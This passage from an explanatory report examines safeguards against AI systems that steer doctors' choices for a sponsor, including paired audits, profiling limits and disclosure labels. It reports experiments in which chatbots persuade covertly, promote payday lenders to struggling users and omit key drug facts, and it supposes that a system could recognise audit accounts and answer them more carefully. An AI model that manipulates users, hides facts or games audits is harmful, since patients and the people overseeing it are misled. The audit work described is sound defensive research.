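The simplest safeguard is to keep advertisements and sponsors' instructions away from the model that writes the answer. In the *Ad-verse Effects* experiment, placing a drug ad before the case changed what models recommended. A shopping experiment suggests that a sponsor gains more by influencing the conversation itself than by buying a place beside it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to promote, so someone choosing blindly would take a promoted book about 20% of the time.

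| How the system promoted the books | People who chose a promoted book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

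(The last column counts anyone who noticed no promotion as having an accuracy of zero.)

Putting the promoted books first had only a small effect, but when the chatbot argued for them, people chose them nearly three times as often as they did on the search page. If doctors respond at all similarly, a platform that sells ad space around its answers, but not the answers themselves, gives up most of the possible influence.

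Separation can still fail. An ad can move a doctor like Adams so close to her threshold that an honest answer beside it takes her past it. Training can also introduce a commercial goal, leaving no ad for anyone to find. And a doctor can't tell from her screen whether two systems are separate.

A company could let the model see a sponsor's wishes but tell it to put users first. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated travel site. Each model had to help someone choose between two flights to Mumbai with similar schedules, one of which cost about twice as much and came from an airline that sponsored the site. GPT-4o recommended the expensive flight 45% of the time, but only 26% when the site's instructions told it to serve only the customer. That is a real improvement, but it's safer to keep the sponsor's wishes out of the model's view than to ask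 the model to ignore them.

### Publishing the system's objective

If a hospital knew that a chatbot's maker had trained it to get its recommendations accepted, the hospital would have a reason to check what the chatbot leaves out. Publishing the training objective takes little effort, and it is one of the few safeguards that could expose a bias that doesn't come from a sponsor.

But knowing the objective doesn't remove the influence. In the Bayesian persuasion model, the doctor knows what the company wants, and the company still gets its 60 prescriptions. The stated objective may also be a poor guide to what the system does. When Maier and colleagues raised the travel site's commission from 1% to 20%, the rate at which GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight changed by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by about 80 points.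 Recommending a more expensive flight to a richer customer may be partly sensible, but nobody could have predicted the size of that difference from the site's commercial terms.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that telling models about a performance incentive did not reliably shape their behaviour. A hospital should therefore ask which metric training rewarded and request test results, rather than rely on a mission statement.

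### Limits on profiling and type-blind policies

Restricting a company's data on doctors can be useful even if the company can still sort them better than chance. In the example with equal numbers of ready and cautious doctors, the company gains from sorting them only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose it can sort doctors with 90% accuracy using prescribing records, but only 65% without them. Removing the records would then eliminate the whole gain from tailoring, and the company would go back to one rule for everyone.

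Under this approach, a doctor's question may still reveal her type. A type-blind policy goes further by forbidding the sender to use the doctor's type, however the sender learned it. When half the doctors are ready, this protects the ready doctors, who each keep the value of 0.2 per patient that tailoring would take away.

This protection disappears once more than two-thirds of doctors are ready. If 80% are ready, the rule aimed at cautious doctors still brings 40 prescriptions per 100 patients, but the less accurate rule, which only ready doctors follow, brings 48 (80% of 60). The company switches to the less accurate rule, and the ready doctors' value falls to 0 again.

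At that point, a ban on tailoring can even do harm, because cautious doctors stop following the software and their suitable patients no longer get the drug.

A hospital could solve this by also setting a minimum accuracy. If it accepted only software whose recommendations are right at least 75% of the time, the company could recommend the drug to no more than 40 patients in 100, however many doctors were ready. Ready doctors would keep their 0.2, and the company would gain nothing by learning who they were. Checking the 75% would be difficult, because the hospital would need to know which patients benefited, and prescribing records don't include that.

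Strict type-blindness is also impractical for a chatbot, which has to respond to what the user asks. If Brook asks about bleeding, a useful answer has to cover bleeding. A more workable rule would let the order and emphasis vary but require every answer about a drug to include the same important facts. Adams would hear about strokes first and Brook about bleeding first, but both would hear about the stomach trouble.

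### An audit for a hidden sponsor

An auditor can test whether a sponsor affects a system's answers by asking the same questions with and without the sponsor's material. Suppose the auditor writes 200 clinical questions, each with at least two acceptable drugs, and gets these results, which are invented for illustration.

| | Without the ad: sponsor's drug | Without the ad: another drug |
|---|---|---|
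| **With the ad: sponsor's drug** | 60 | 26 |
| **With the ad: another drug** | 8 | 106 |

The system recommended the sponsor's drug for 68 questions without the ad (34%) and 86 with it (43%). To judge whether chance could explain this difference, the *McNemar test* uses only the 34 questions where the system recommended the drug in one condition but not the other, since the other 166 provide no evidence of the ad's effect. Language models often vary their answers at random, but random changes should go in each direction about equally often, or about 17 times each. Here, 26 answers changed to the sponsor's drug and 8 changed away from it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 1,000.

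Asking the same questions with and without the ad makes the audit much more sensitive. If the auditor had asked 200 questions with the ad and a different 200 without it, the difference between 34% and 43% could plausibly have been due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

Maier and colleagues used the same test to compare answers with and without a user's request for a neutral comparison. Out of 1,000 pairs, the request removed a sponsored recommendation in 465 and introduced one in 6. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which other model classified the answers. An early version of their software cut off the classifying model before it finished reasoning, which produced a rate of 4.7%. The choice of classifier affected comparisons within pairs much less, which is another reason to use them. An auditor should still publish the code and have clinicians check a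 sample by hand.

A paired audit needs a version of the system without the sponsor, so the company usually has to cooperate. It also can't detect commercial bias that training has built into both versions.

### An audit for hidden tailoring

Here the auditor keeps the patient and the question the same and changes only what the system knows about the doctor. AI developers already run a simple form of this test to measure sycophancy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a test that used two versions of real questions, such as one about UFO sightings. In one version the user thinks aliens are real, and in the other the user thinks they aren't. The two answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs. But when a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the same model changed its answer only 4% of the time. A model can therefore resist wrong suggestions about facts and still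 give different users quite different accounts of a subject, as the chatbot did with Adams and Brook.

For a clinical tool, the auditor also needs a list of facts that every doctor should hear. Suppose the auditor asks 100 questions about the blood thinner from each of three accounts with different histories, and counts how many answers include each fact. These numbers are also invented.

| Fact in the answer | Doctor who doubts the benefit | Doctor who fears bleeding | Doctor who already favours the drug |
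|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer strokes | 96 | 41 | 60 |
| No more serious bleeding | 38 | 95 | 57 |
| More patients stopped because of stomach trouble | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The top two rows show that the system tailors its answers, though a good tutor's answers might differ in a similar way. The bottom row is stronger evidence against the system because it shows that the system hides the stomach trouble from everyone. An auditor who looked only for differences between doctors would miss this. The system also fails the test in the last column, which distinguishes teaching from selling.

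A company could recognise test accounts and give them unusually careful answers. Logs of real conversations avoid this problem, and Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A useful log would record the question, the answer, the model version, any sponsor's material the model was given, and the information it had about the doctor. Doctors ask about different patients, so comparing the answers they received isn't enough. The auditor should rerun a real question from the log with another doctor's profile, changing nothing else.

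The logs themselves are a risk because a company would want to use a record of everything a doctor has been unsure about to profile her. An independent body should therefore control access to the logs.

Audits may help even when they miss some of the influence, because a company that fears discovery may have to persuade less. In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to avoid being noticed cut its success rate from 61.2% to 40.7%.

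### What AI developers test

Developers have begun to test their models for manipulation, but the tests have little to do with a doctor choosing between two acceptable drugs.

The most thorough study is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or health with the model or read cards that favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, with instructions to use manipulative techniques in half of them and not to deceive in the rest.

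In the health experiment, participants chose between two fictional supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The model told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but neither version of the model clearly affected whether people gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement or asked to consult an adviser. The model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Results differed so much between topics and countries that Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

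They also counted how often the model used eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two versions changed people's minds about equally well. Counting techniques is therefore a poor way to measure influence. The eight include appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency, but not the omission of an important fact, so Adams's chatbot could have scored zero.

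Google DeepMind (2026) describes these experiments as the foundation of its manipulation testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause harm "at severe scale". For biological weapons and some other dangers, the policy also tracks a lower level of capability that could cause significant but not severe harm, but it doesn't do so for manipulation. A chatbot that led thousands of doctors to prescribe a more expensive drug might never reach the threshold.

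The only test of manipulation in the Grok 4.20 document is a word game in which Grok tries to trick another AI model into saying a secret word. Grok won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion. A low win rate against another model is weak evidence about how Grok would affect a doctor. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* found that a model's ranking on one manipulation task doesn't predict its ranking on another, so even a good score on a harder game might not apply to other tasks. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) says that AI's persuasive ability is much less well understood than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

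Many models don't refuse to serve a sponsor against the user's interests. Maier and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, then had a user in financial trouble ask for help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o named a lender or this type of loan in all 200 trials, and ten open models, some released in 2026, did so in 95.8% of trials.

### What the clinician can do

Forming a judgement before reading the AI's advice should make a doctor harder to steer, because she has something to compare the advice with. The evidence is mixed. In the Columbia dermatology study, more physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, but the difference was only three or four people. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a larger comparison by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found no clear advantage to answering before seeing the AI's analysis. Seventy US physicians worked through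 written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Those who gave their own answers first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

That result isn't evidence against independent judgement as a defence against a sponsor. The AI in this trial was honest and usually better than the physicians, so its influence helped them. The trial was also too small to detect a difference of a few points between the two orders.

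In a study by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before the AI pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The researchers conclude that the physician's view sometimes influenced the model despite the instructions. A doctor should therefore write down her opinion where the AI can't read it, and share it only after the AI has answered. This also leaves the system with less information for tailoring its messages to her.

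She can also ask for the evidence on the other side. In the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues had users add a sentence asking for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten open models, this cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%, while asking the model to act as an independent adviser cut them only to 20.1%. The table prompt must have worked partly because it told the model to choose by price, and there is no such simple criterion for choosing a drug. Still, Adams could ask for a table of every outcome in the main trial for both drugs, including why patients stopped taking them. The answer would then have to mention the stomach trouble or leave a visible gap. This only works if she thinks to ask and has time to read the table.

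The software could do some of this automatically. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians eight kinds of information about difficult sepsis cases, such as unusual features of the patient, what other doctors had done, and the predicted risk under whichever plan the physician selected. Each kind affected their thinking differently, for example by helping them resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative. The study examined physicians' reasoning and doesn't show that patients would do better. A sponsor that controlled the display could also choose which contradictions to point out.

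Another safeguard is a warning cue that prompts the doctor to be careful before she accepts an answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial with 72 physicians, studies such cues as a remedy for diagnostic mistakes. Doctors may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, while a warning that appears only on doubtful answers requires a system that can identify them. Neither kind is well suited to answers that mislead through selective facts. A warning that an answer may be wrong could lead Adams to check the stroke figure, but she would find it correct.

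### Why labels and explanations disappoint

In the book experiment, one group of participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. They still chose a promoted book 55.5% of the time, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points. Even with the labels, most people failed to identify which books the chatbot had favoured. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected a book's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot.

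Wei and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, similarly report that telling people about AI's role changes their opinion of the content more readily than it changes what they select or share. Disclosure can also reveal that a system adapts to its user without revealing how it adapted a particular answer.

A more basic problem for a doctor is that a label can make her suspicious without supplying the missing fact. If Adams distrusts the whole answer, she disregards the true stroke result and still doesn't know about the stomach trouble.

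Explanations should work better, since they give the doctor something to check. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper, shows why a company might prefer to leave them out. An AI can disagree with a doctor because it detected something she missed or because it interprets the same findings differently, and the first reason is more persuasive. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is clear, but the AI classifies it as showing cancer. She would order a biopsy if she thought the probability of cancer was at least 50%. Her estimate rises to 70% if she learns that the AI detected a shadow she overlooked, but only to 40% if she learns that it flagged a shadow she had already judged harmless.

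With explanations, she orders a biopsy only in the first case. Without them, she can't tell which case she is in. If both are equally common, her probability is 55% each time, so she always follows the AI. The company has grouped strong cases with weak ones, much as the drug company's software grouped 30 suitable patients with 30 unsuitable ones. The effect is greater on a radiologist who knows she often overlooks things, because she is more likely to assume the AI saw something she didn't.

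Li and colleagues don't think this is necessarily bad. Less skilled doctors may reject good advice to look competent. If an unexplained AI persuades skilled doctors too, following it becomes less embarrassing. A doctor who can't see the AI's reasons may also gather more evidence. But the AI in their model gives its honest judgement, so these benefits don't justify letting a sponsored system hide its reasons.

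Real people can instead find explained advice more convincing, even when it is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, paid 257 medical students in China for accurate diagnoses. The students gave the probability of each diagnosis before and after seeing advice from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Students who were initially unsure gained 13.8 points from explained advice that was right and lost 14.4 points when it was wrong.

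The explanations made all the advice more persuasive and didn't help students tell good advice from bad. Students responded to correct explained advice as if the AI were right 88.2% of the time. Khanna and colleagues report a net gain of 3.2 points from explanations, but this seems to leave out the losses. Weighting the gains and losses by how often the AI was right gives a net gain of about 1.9 points. The gain would disappear if the AI were right only about half the time, as the drug company's recommendations to ready doctors are.

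These two findings are compatible because the radiologist in the model can judge whether a reason is good, while many of the students apparently couldn't. So explanations probably protect an expert in her own field better than they protect a beginner or a specialist asking about another field. The findings also suggest that the sender shouldn't be free to decide when to explain, because it could explain only when that helped its case.

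Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident, which they calculate would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. This requires the AI's confidence to match how often it is right. On a set of very hard exam questions, Grok 4.20's stated confidence was typically off by 19 percentage points. That is a large improvement on Grok 4's 58 points, but still too unreliable for deciding what a doctor gets to see. Hiding the reasons for doubtful advice would also make errors harder for the doctor to find.

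### Which safeguard for which threat?

A hospital choosing safeguards should begin with the threat, because a measure that works well against one can be useless against another.

| Threat | Safeguards most likely to help | Safeguards likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sponsor | Keeping ads away from the model, publishing payments, paired runs with and without the sponsor | Comparing doctors, if all of them get the same slant |
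| Hidden tailoring | The same important facts for everyone, limits on profiling, rerunning questions under other profiles | Fact-checking, "sponsored" labels |
| Honest error | Judging the case first, explanations the doctor can check, warning cues | Publishing payments, separating ads from answers |

No test for tailoring would have flagged Purdue's pain alert, because it treated all doctors alike. But a reviewer with the national guideline and a list of facts that doctors needed would have noticed that the menu presented extended-release opioids as just another option. A chatbot trained to get its advice accepted has no sponsor to disclose and no ad to remove, so a paired run would find nothing. A reviewer with the same list of facts would still notice that the chatbot had left out the stomach trouble.
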